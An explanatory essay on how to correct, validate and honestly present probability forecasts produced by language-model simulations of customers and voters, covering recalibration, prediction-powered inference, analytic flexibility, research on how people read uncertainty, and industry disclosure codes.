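Here s is the number of successes among n similar past cases, r is the base rate, and m sets how strongly the base rate counts. Suppose 10 past launches had a simulation frequency near 73%, and 4 of them succeeded. If 55% of all launches succeed and m = 20, the corrected probability is (4 + 11)/30, or 50%. If 40 out of 100 such launches had succeeded, the corrected probability would be 42.5%, much closer to the observed 40%.

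The right m depends on how much true success rates differ between groups of launches. A value of 20 suits rates that typically differ from the base rate by about 11 percentage points. A penalty on large values of b has a similar effect for the logistic curve. It keeps forecasts near the base rate until the outcomes justify giving the simulation more weight.

### Prediction-powered inference

Without a track record, a company can still collect human answers to the question it cares about now. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a way to combine them with simulated answers in 2023, under the name prediction-powered inference:

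corrected average = average of all the simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in a human sample

Suppose a company simulates 10,000 customers answering a yes/no question, and 62% of the answers are yes. The company also asks 400 real people and simulates each of them. 51% of the real answers are yes, compared with 60% of the simulated ones. The simulation overstates the yes rate by 9 points for this group, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 62 − 9, or 53%.

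The simulated share of yes answers is 2 points lower for these 400 people than for the whole population, which suggests that the sample contains a few too many people who would say no. The method therefore adds 2 points to the human result, raising the estimate from 51% to 53%. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) explains that this inference is valid even when the predictions are biased, because the human sample measures the bias. The paper also develops a version that uses the whole predicted distribution for each person.

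The gain in precision depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. Suppose each simulated answer is a probability that the person says yes, and these probabilities have a variance of 0.05. The real answers have a variance of about 0.25, and the gaps between real and simulated answers have a variance of 0.20. The variance of the corrected estimate is then 0.20/400 + 0.05/10,000, or 0.000505. A survey without any simulation would need 0.25/0.000505, or about 495 people, to be equally precise. (If the simulated answers were plain yes or no, with the same variance of the gaps, the 400 people would be worth about 477.)

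The 95% interval for the corrected estimate is ±4.4 points, compared with ±4.9 for the 400 people alone. An interval based only on the 10,000 simulated answers would be ±0.4 points around 62%, which looks far more precise but is centered on the wrong value. Even unlimited simulated answers would raise the effective size of the human sample only from 495 to 500 people.

A company can turn the corrected share into the probability of an event, such as more than half of all customers saying yes. If it has no other information, the 400 people's answers alone give a probability of about 66%, the corrected estimate gives 91%, and the simulated answers alone give almost exactly 100%. All three figures concern what customers would say. To forecast purchases, the company needs to make the real offer to the 400 people and record who buys.

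If simulated answers are a poor guide to real ones, adding them can make the estimate worse. With yes/no simulated answers that had no relation to the real ones, the 400 people would be worth only about 200. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by multiplying the adjustment by a number λ:

corrected average = human average + λ · (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the sample)

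In the example, λ = 1 gives 53%, and λ = 0 gives 51%, the result from the human data alone. The company chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. With reasonably large samples, the estimate is then at least as precise as the human-only result.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning. The share of human answers that a study can save is about equal to the share of the variation in people's answers that the model explains, which is the square of the correlation between them. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 human answers. With unlimited simulated answers, it implies:

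| Correlation between simulated and real answers | Variation explained | What 400 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | About 417 people |
| 0.45 | 20% | About 500 |
| 0.71 | 50% | About 800 |
| 0.90 | 81% | About 2,100 |

Peng and colleagues tested twins on new questions and found a correlation of 0.20. A simulation with that correlation would save a company about 17 of 417 interviews.

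### Does needing human data defeat the purpose?

People buy simulations largely to avoid surveys, so a correction that needs a survey may seem pointless. The small savings so far partly support this objection. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and that the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for averages, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Unlimited predictions would have added the equivalent of only about 150 more human decisions. In two large social surveys, Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14% from a starting sample of 100 people.

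Better models may raise these figures, but probably not without limit. Hullman argues in a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, that human behaviour in fields like psychology is so noisy that even the best possible model would predict it poorly. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and their view on one political issue may do little to predict their view on another.

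Whether the mixture is worthwhile depends on the price of each kind of answer. Suppose a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs 1 cent. In the example above, 10,000 simulated answers cost $100 and replace 95 additional human answers, which would cost $475. With a correlation of 0.20, the same $100 replaces only about 16 human answers, which would cost $80, so the company would do better to skip the simulation.

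Researchers who have enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would often be just as happy using that data alone, a possibility Hullman and colleagues raise. There is a stronger case for combining human and simulated answers when precision matters a great deal and each human answer is expensive, as in trials of health interventions.

The objection is weaker against recalibration, because a company can reuse its record of past launches for every similar launch, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new human answers for each new question. But recalibration requires an extra assumption, that the next launch will resemble the earlier ones.

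### Sharper randomised trials

Predictions can also make a randomised trial more precise without replacing any participants. Before the trial, the shop could have a model predict how likely each customer is to buy. The shop would then subtract each prediction from what the customer actually did and compare the average difference in the two groups. This reduces the advantage of a group that happens to have more keen buyers. Even bad predictions don't bias the estimated effect, because they don't depend on who gets the offer.

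Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tried this on three earlier studies with GPT-4o-mini. The best result came from a trial that made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read and counted their citations three years later. The model read the titles and abstracts of pairs of papers, predicted which paper would get more citations, and compared the two on ten traits, such as writing quality. For papers in the journal *Science*, adding scores based on these judgments improved precision as much as increasing the sample by nearly 50%.

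The gains were much smaller in the two studies of people. In a trial of an algebra course with 19,053 students, using the predictions helped as much as adding 3% more participants. In a study of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges, the predictions did not help. When Lowe and colleagues first prompted the model to predict directly whether each defendant would reoffend, it predicted that none would, so they had it compare defendants in pairs.

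The difference probably comes from the information available. The abstracts contained a lot that the original four variables about each paper did not, and ordinary regressions can't take text as input. The students already had scores from an earlier test, which left little for the model to add. A shop with long written enquiries from its customers may therefore gain more than one that knows only their age and past purchases.

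Leakage is a particular danger here because the model may have learned the papers' later citation counts during training. Its predictions could then contain part of the treatment's effect, which would bias the estimate. Lowe and colleagues found that, in all five journals, the ten quality scores helped more than the direct predictions of citations. They would expect the opposite if the model were recalling the counts, so the result is reassuring, though it is only indirect evidence against leakage.

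In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka extend the approach to trials that measure outcomes for only some participants but have predictions for all of them. Under their conditions, the estimates are unbiased even in small samples. Van Loon and Kanopka likewise treat the predictions as extra measurements rather than substitutes for people.

### Why a good match elsewhere isn't enough

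A company might hope to skip new human data because its simulation has matched people before. Hullman and colleagues call this reasoning heuristic validation. For example, some researchers found that language models reproduce the main results of trust games and concluded that the models can be used to study human trust more broadly.

They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to give two conditions that would justify using simulated answers without correction. The model must not have seen the test questions, or similar ones, in training, and its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

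Small errors can violate the second condition. Errors that differ between groups can cancel in the average and still distort the comparison between the groups, as with the simulated city and rural customers. In an experiment by Egami and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

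Checking this condition for a new question requires human answers to that question, and a company with enough of them would have little need for the simulation. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the condition because it measures the error directly. However, the human sample must come from the same population as the simulated people, or the researcher must be able to weight it to match, and the model must not have been trained on the sample's answers. The sample must also be large enough, and even then the correction is right on average but can be wrong in any one study.

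A company can generalise safely from tested questions to untested ones if it defines the whole set in advance. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton did this with economic games. A shop could list 200 combinations of product, price and discount, and pick 40 at random to test on real customers. It would use 20 of these to choose its prompts and the other 20 to measure the simulation's accuracy. Because the second 20 are a random sample, the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for the rest of the list, with a margin of error that the shop can calculate. The estimate doesn't apply to products that aren't on the list.

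### How many people a simulation is worth

Researchers have also tried to express the value of a simulation as a number of people. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define the equivalent sample size as the smallest number of real cases from which an ordinary statistical method could learn to predict as accurately as the language model. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of people in a long-running US household survey and had it predict four facts about them. The survey data came out after the model's training ended. They then trained two standard methods on larger and larger samples from the survey until these caught up:

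| What GPT-4 predicted | Its error | Worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person owns a home | Wrong for 24% | 590 to 676 people |
| Whether the person drinks | Wrong for 40% | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | Typically $12.50 off | 17 to 20 people |
| Whether the person smokes | Wrong for 23% | 1 person |

The ranges come from the two methods, and each figure is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. GPT-4 was about as accurate on smoking as on homeownership, but its predictions about smoking had no demonstrable value, probably because most people don't smoke and always answering "no" is also right most of the time.

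*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* instead measures how well simulated answers estimate a population's average. In it, Huang, Wu and Wang use past questions with known human answers to limit how many simulated answers count towards a confidence interval. Beyond that limit, the intervals start to miss the human averages too often. For a 95% interval, the researchers accept misses on 2.5% of the past questions rather than 5%, to allow for sampling error in the human averages.

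On 385 questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 real people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils, all eight were equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. A sample of 58 people gives a 95% interval of about ±13 points for a share near 50%, and a sample of 20 gives about ±22. A company could use such figures to put error margins on simulated answers to a new question without surveying anyone, as long as the new question resembles the old ones. The promised coverage is an average over questions, so the intervals may miss the true value much more often on an unusual question.

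The figures of 590 people for homeownership and 58 for opinions aren't comparable, because predicting individuals and estimating an average are different tasks. A seller who advertises that a model is "worth 600 respondents" should state the task, the questions and the method of comparison.

### What breaks a correction

**A different population** changes the gap between simulated and real answers. In the earlier example, the simulated answers were 9 points too high among the 400 people. Suppose those people all live in cities, but half of the company's customers are rural, and the simulated answers are 1 point too high for rural customers. The right correction is then 5 points, which makes the estimate 57% instead of 53%. If the sample includes some rural people, the company can give them more weight. If it includes none, the company can't find out that the gap is different for rural customers.

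**Changing the question** can reverse the direction of the error. A simulation may overestimate interest in a discount and underestimate interest in a subscription, so a correction measured on discounts would lower a subscription forecast that is already too low. The discrepancy term in an agent-based model has the same weakness when a modeller applies it to a new kind of product.

**A different period** can also make a correction wrong. Forecasters who had corrected the 2026 polls for the errors of 2016, 2020 and 2024 would have moved them further from the result. A company that fitted its curve during an economic boom should expect it to be off in a recession. It should give recent outcomes more weight, even though this leaves it with effectively less data to fit the curve.

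**A new version of the model** makes the old curve obsolete. Suppose the company fitted a = −0.2 and b = 0.5 to an overconfident model, and the supplier then replaces it with a well-calibrated one. The old curve would still turn 73% into 57%, which is now an error of 16 points. Rerunning past launches on the new model may not help, because of leakage. Prediction-powered inference works better after an update, because the company can simulate the same 400 people with the new model and reuse their real answers, provided those answers are still current and have stayed private.

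**An event without precedent** has no past outcomes to which a correction could be fitted. The company can start from the base rate of a broader group of events, but the choice of group may affect the estimate more than the simulation does. To estimate the chance that a new law will cause a boycott, it could look at all new laws or only at those that angered its customers, and get very different rates. Even thirty years without a boycott are compatible with any yearly probability from 0% to about 10%. Extreme forecasts call for similar caution, because a curve fitted to simulation frequencies between 30% and 80% has no data to support it at 99%.

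### Choosing the prompt after seeing the answer

All these corrections assume that the company settled on its simulation before looking at the results. But it has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and the details in each persona, and it can keep changing them until the output looks right.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much the setup of a simulation affects its results. Cummins took 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about feelings towards Black and white Americans, and simulated them in 252 ways. Among the real people, the two scores had a correlation of 0.26. Across the simulations, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest setup, at 0.24, used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. With everything else unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 gave 0.00 and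 a temperature of 1.5 gave −0.18.

No setup was best on every measure. Setups that ranked people more accurately on the justice questionnaire tended to do slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires. A setup that matched the distribution of answers well on one questionnaire was no more likely to match it on the other.

Cummins also repeated part of the study by Argyle and colleagues that helped to start this field, using 500 of the original survey participants and 66 setups. Cummins tested whether the simulation reproduced which answers go together, such as party and vote. The original simulation's pattern had a correlation of 0.72 with the human one. Among the 53 setups that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Someone who tried only one setup could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works.

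Picking the setup that does best on past data can make it look more accurate than it is. Cummins split the 85 people in half and chose the setup that best reproduced the correlation in one half. Its error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. Some of this gap comes from the small sample, since the correlation among the real people also differed between the halves (0.17 and 0.36). With the 500 survey participants, the best setup's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Selecting a setup can therefore work, but it takes many human answers and a separate set of them to check the choice.

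The same thing happens with forecasts of events. Suppose a company tries 100 setups on 20 past launches, and all of them guess independently at random. There is an 88% chance that at least one will get 15 or more launches right. A sales presentation that showed only that setup would look impressive.

Prediction-powered inference can also go wrong. If the company tries 50 prompts on its 400 people and keeps the one that fits their answers best, the gap between simulated and human answers will look smaller and less variable than it really is. The company could instead choose the prompt with 100 of the people and estimate the correction from the other 300.

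Cummins recommends preregistration as the remedy. Before generating any answers, researchers write down what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with, and how they will score the match. They also list the setups they consider reasonable and report the results of all of them. For a forecast, a company would register the probability before the event, along with the exact model version, the prompts, the number of runs, the rule for coding the answers and the recalibration curve. Verasight did something similar when it froze its Senate forecasts five weeks before the 2026 election.

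Registering forecasts doesn't make a bad simulation accurate, and a seller could still register twenty forecasts and advertise only the one that came true. Buyers should therefore ask for the complete list of registered forecasts and calculate the Brier score for all of them.

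## How should the uncertainty be shown to the people who use the forecast?

A manager can misread a simulated probability even after the company has corrected it. "730 of 1,000 simulations ended in a purchase" is accurate, but a busy reader may mistake it for a survey result and think the simulations were customers. Researchers have tested how people interpret probabilities, ranges and words such as "likely" in election forecasts and official statistics, and how they judge a language model's answers. No published experiments seem to have tested how people read the output of simulated customers or voters, so advice on that has to rely on this related research.

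### What "730 of 1,000" suggests

Counts are often easier to grasp than percentages. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, give a medical example: of 10,000 people who take a test, 600 test positive, and 150 of those have the disease. A patient who tests positive can see that their chance of having the disease is one in four, because the 600 are people in the same position. Counts are less natural for a single event such as an election, because "in 10,000 simulations of this election" doesn't refer to anything a reader has seen or will see.

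With simulated customers there is a further problem, because nearly the same words could describe real people:

| Display | What someone counted | 95% interval | What the interval is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 of 1,000 customers said yes | Real answers | 70% to 76% | What customers say |
| 73 of 100 earlier offers with this forecast paid off | Real outcomes | 64% to 82% | How often such forecasts come true |
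| 730 of 1,000 simulations ended in a purchase | Runs of one program | 70% to 76% | What the program would give after many more runs |

The 100 earlier offers are by far the best evidence for a forecast, even though they have the widest interval and a reader who judges by sample size would rank them last.

Gelman and colleagues suggest that counts have the advantage of drawing attention to the less likely outcome, which people tend to ignore when they see a percentage. "270 of 1,000 runs ended without a purchase" might help a manager who treats a 73% chance of a purchase as a certainty. But a company with a record of real outcomes can get the same benefit by counting those instead of simulated runs.

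### When readers take a chance for a share

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some participants saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. The two numbers came from the same hypothetical polls, in which a vote share of 55% meant an 87% chance of winning. All the participants then estimated both:

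| Forecast shown | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide. Across all the races, 8.6% of those who saw only the chance of winning gave a vote share within a point of that number, probably because they had confused the two. Among those who saw both the chance of winning and the vote share, only 2.1% did so.

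In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a game in which voting cost $1 and a player gained or lost $2 depending on which team won. When the forecast gave one team a 70% chance of winning instead of 50%, players voted 3.4 percentage points less often. Westwood and colleagues concluded that forecasts like those of 2016 could lower turnout.

The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the participants were underconfident, not overconfident, and that the paper shouldn't have been published. Gelman (2020) reviews the dispute in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* and sees no evidence for Silver's objection. I think the table above shows some evidence for it, since people who read 87% answered 70%.

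 But the same people also expected a landslide, so both sides have a point: readers hedge the chance and exaggerate the margin.

Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found the same confusion in their experiments. In one, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast vote share was 52.6%. Urminsky and Shen doubt the effect on turnout, because the format made no significant difference to voting intentions among 854 people. A co-author of *Projecting Confidence* replied that 93% of people in such surveys say they will vote, which leaves little room for an effect. Gelman considers the misreading well supported and the effect on turnout undecided.

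A manager who sees an 87% chance of reaching a sales target may expect sales far above it, even when the forecast is only slightly above. The display should show the expected sales and the target next to the chance.

### Ranges, warnings and trust

Sellers may lose less of a client's trust by showing uncertainty as a range than by describing it in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a minimum and maximum, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.5 with the figure alone, 4.3 with the range (not a significant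 difference) and 3.5 with the verbal statement.

Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. In a further test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Those who read "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who read only "3.9%", but trusted it about as much. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that unquantified warnings lowered trust more than ranges did, and advises against replacing a known range with a general statement.

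These were official statistics about the present, mostly with modest ranges. A sales forecast of 43% to 100% might well put a client off. If nobody has checked the simulation against real customers, the client is right to trust it less.

Readers may also notice a range without taking in its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. In the Senate experiment, adding a 2-point margin of error to the vote share did not change people's estimates or their certainty. A display should therefore show what the ends of the range would mean, for example that the offer would lose money at the low end.

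Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers, because people assign very different probabilities to them. If a language model writes the summary, it may also not use the words as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such phrases and the average probability people gave each, with a mean of 336 ratings per phrase. They used these averages to convert the phrases in language models' answers into numbers. The numbers helped to tell right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight tests, but GPT-4o's phrases were worse than chance on one set of school mathematics problems. Models often attached much less uncertainty to "possible" than people did. A company that wants words in its reports should print the number beside them.

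### How wide an honest range is

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised policy forecasts for what he calls "incredible certitude". Analysts can nearly always get a precise answer by making strong assumptions, but the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the answer. Manski wants analysts to show how the range of possible answers widens as they drop the assumptions they can't defend.

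To apply this to the shop's 73% forecast, suppose the shop has made 24 similar offers. On average, 55% of customers accepted. Acceptance rates for individual offers typically differed from that average by 15 points, and the simulation typically missed by 15 points in no consistent direction. The average and the simulation are then equally good guides to the next offer. If their errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate is halfway between 55% and 73%, or 64%, with a typical error of 15/√2, or 10.6 points.

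| What the shop assumes | 95% range for the share who accept |
|---|---|
| Simulated customers decide exactly as real ones do | 70% to 76% |
| The simulation misses by as much as before, and the new offer resembles the earlier ones | 43% to 85% |
| The simulation misses by as much as before | 43% to 100% |
| Nothing about how simulated and real customers compare | 0% to 100% |

One objection to showing the uncertainty is that nobody can use a forecast of 0% to 100%, and that a manager who gets a page of caveats will ignore either the caveats or the forecast. Van der Bles and colleagues cite Osman and colleagues, who argue that the push for transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

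Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. If the offer pays for itself once 30% of customers accept, a range of 43% to 85% is enough to go ahead. If it needs 60%, the shop should first try the offer on some real customers, because the range includes rates below 60%. A range of 70% to 76% would have hidden the need for that test. Caveats that could not change the decision can go in an appendix.

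### Charts that show the spread

A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes. The software cuts the distribution into, say, 20 slices of equal probability and draws one dot for each along a scale. For the shop's forecast of 64%, 13 of the 20 dots lie above the 60% needed to break even, so a manager can count the dots and see that the chance of breaking even is about 65%.

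Hypothetical outcome plots are animations that show one possible result after another. The shop's plot might show 58% acceptance, then 71%, then 49%. Gelman and colleagues report that in several experiments, these two kinds of chart helped people estimate probabilities more accurately, and sometimes make better decisions, than error bars or smooth curves did. But in one study, fewer than 20% of the people who saw animated plots worked out how to read them properly. The New York Times used a jittering needle on election night in 2016, which made the uncertainty hard to ignore and angered many readers.

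A clear chart can't correct a distribution that is too narrow. If the software based the 20 dots on sampling error alone, all of them would lie between 70% and 76%, and the manager would underestimate the uncertainty even after reading the chart correctly.

Showing too many digits can also make a forecast look more precise than it may be. Gelman and colleagues consider a 2020 forecast that gave Joe Biden 54% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If he needed 51.7% to win, as they assume, his chance of winning was about 87%. Lowering his expected vote by half a point, which no forecaster could rule out, reduces that chance to about 82%. They conclude that even the last digit of a whole percentage carries no information, though rounding to the nearest ten would turn 96% into 100%. In the shop's case, a one-point change in the expected share moves the chance of breaking even by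 about 3.5 points, so the display should be no more exact than "about 65%".

### Fluent answers and perceived confidence

Simulation software often shows what the simulated customers said as well as how many of them bought. Experiments with quiz questions suggest that this text could make the number more convincing than it should be. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct from its explanations. With the models' usual explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have been more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations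 left out useful information about which answers were likely to be correct.

Longer explanations from the model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" made people less confident. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately whether the model was right. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, partly because most of them knew too little about the subject to improve on the model's answers.

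The models in that study are now old, and a quiz answer differs from a simulated customer's opinion. Still, a page of lively interviews beside the 73% probably makes the number more persuasive, even though the interviews come from the same model and can't independently confirm it. Names and faces could add to the effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied more on models that seemed human or explained their answers.

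Showing uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, found that marking uncertainty on individual word fragments made people agree with the model more. Marking it on the relations stated in the answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A simulation tool should therefore show its uncertainty next to a way to check the forecast, such as a button that sends the offer to 200 real customers.

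### The 73% message, rewritten

With the 24 earlier offers, the shop's software could replace "73% (730 of 1,000 simulations)" with this:

> **About 65% of the customers who get this offer will probably accept it by 31 January 2027.** The likely range is 50% to 80%, which allows for the simulation's past errors. There is about a two in three chance that enough customers (60%) will accept for the offer to pay for itself. On the last 24 offers, 55% of customers accepted on average, and the simulation typically missed by 15 points. For this offer, the simulation alone gave 73%. All 24 offers went to city customers, but one in five customers on this mailing list is rural, and nobody has tested the simulation on rural customers. No real customer has seen this offer yet.

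The first sentence of the message names an outcome and a date, so anyone can check it in February. The range is 80%, rounded outwards; a 95% range would be roughly 45% to 85%. The message gives the share as a percentage and the chance as "two in three", which makes them harder to confuse. It also includes the average of past offers, so the manager can see how far the simulation moved the forecast.

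The number of runs has moved to the technical notes. The warning about rural customers follows advice from Gelman and colleagues, who suggest that forecasters explain why something is unknown when they can't put a number on it. The warning is more useful than "results may vary" because the manager could act on it by leaving rural customers off the list.

If the shop had made no earlier offers, the software would have no basis for most of this message. It would have no average or typical miss, and therefore no range.

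### When to leave the probability out

If a simulation has no track record on similar cases, it may be better not to show a probability. People can still use the simulation to choose which of several offers to test first, or to identify objections customers might raise.

A ranking should show only the differences that the simulation can support. If five versions of an advertisement have nearly the same simulated effect, the display should group them as a tie instead of listing them from first to fifth. It should also state that even the top version may not increase sales.

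A list of possible reactions might read: "Some simulated customers asked whether they could cancel. Some compared the price with a rival's." It should leave out how many did so, because "312 of 1,000 mentioned the price" would again look like a probability. The list will also miss some real reactions. Chen's simulated customers kept asking about the price when real ones went silent, so an objection's absence from the list is no evidence that real customers won't have it.

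Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, has proposed similar rules for political parties that use simulated focus groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), he says parties should not use these groups to learn how voters understand politics. They may use them to test a message if the decision is minor and reversible, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. The rules also depend on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones.

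Even if the company doesn't show users a probability, it should record the simulation frequency privately so that it can score the forecast later. Those scores may eventually give it the track record it needs to show a probability.

### What professional codes require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its ethics code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines participants and respondents as human beings and requires researchers to identify any AI-generated cases in a study. Researchers should not call such data a "poll" or "survey". Reporting that "730 of 1,000 respondents would buy" would therefore break the code if the respondents were simulated.

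Under the accompanying disclosure checklist, AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), researchers should describe how they generated the responses, how many came from humans, and at what stage someone validated the AI's output. If they don't know, they have to say so. The checklist has rules on margins of error for random samples and volunteer samples, but no separate rule for simulated respondents. The code's general ban on implying more confidence than the method warrants still seems to cover "73% ± 2.8".

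An international code from the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a research industry association, requires market researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). They must also supply enough technical detail for the client to judge whether the results are valid. When they publish findings, they must disclose any significant role that synthetic data played.

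The Insights Association, the US trade body for market research, gives similar guidance. Courtright, in *Code in Action*, writes that reports should state whether findings come from people, simulated participants or both, and should not present the two as equivalent without validation. Courtright also raises concerns about consent, because people who answered a survey may not expect a company to build digital twins from their answers.

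Labels matter most once a number leaves the company that produced it. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, told Karpas of a concern that politicians will get their picture of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public as fact. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the site excludes AI-generated polls from its averages, where readers could no longer tell them apart from real ones.

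The AAPOR and ICC/ESOMAR codes apply to research, so a software company that sells "predictions" might argue that they don't cover its product. Neither code requires a seller to report how often its earlier forecasts came true. A buyer who wants that figure has to ask for it in the contract.
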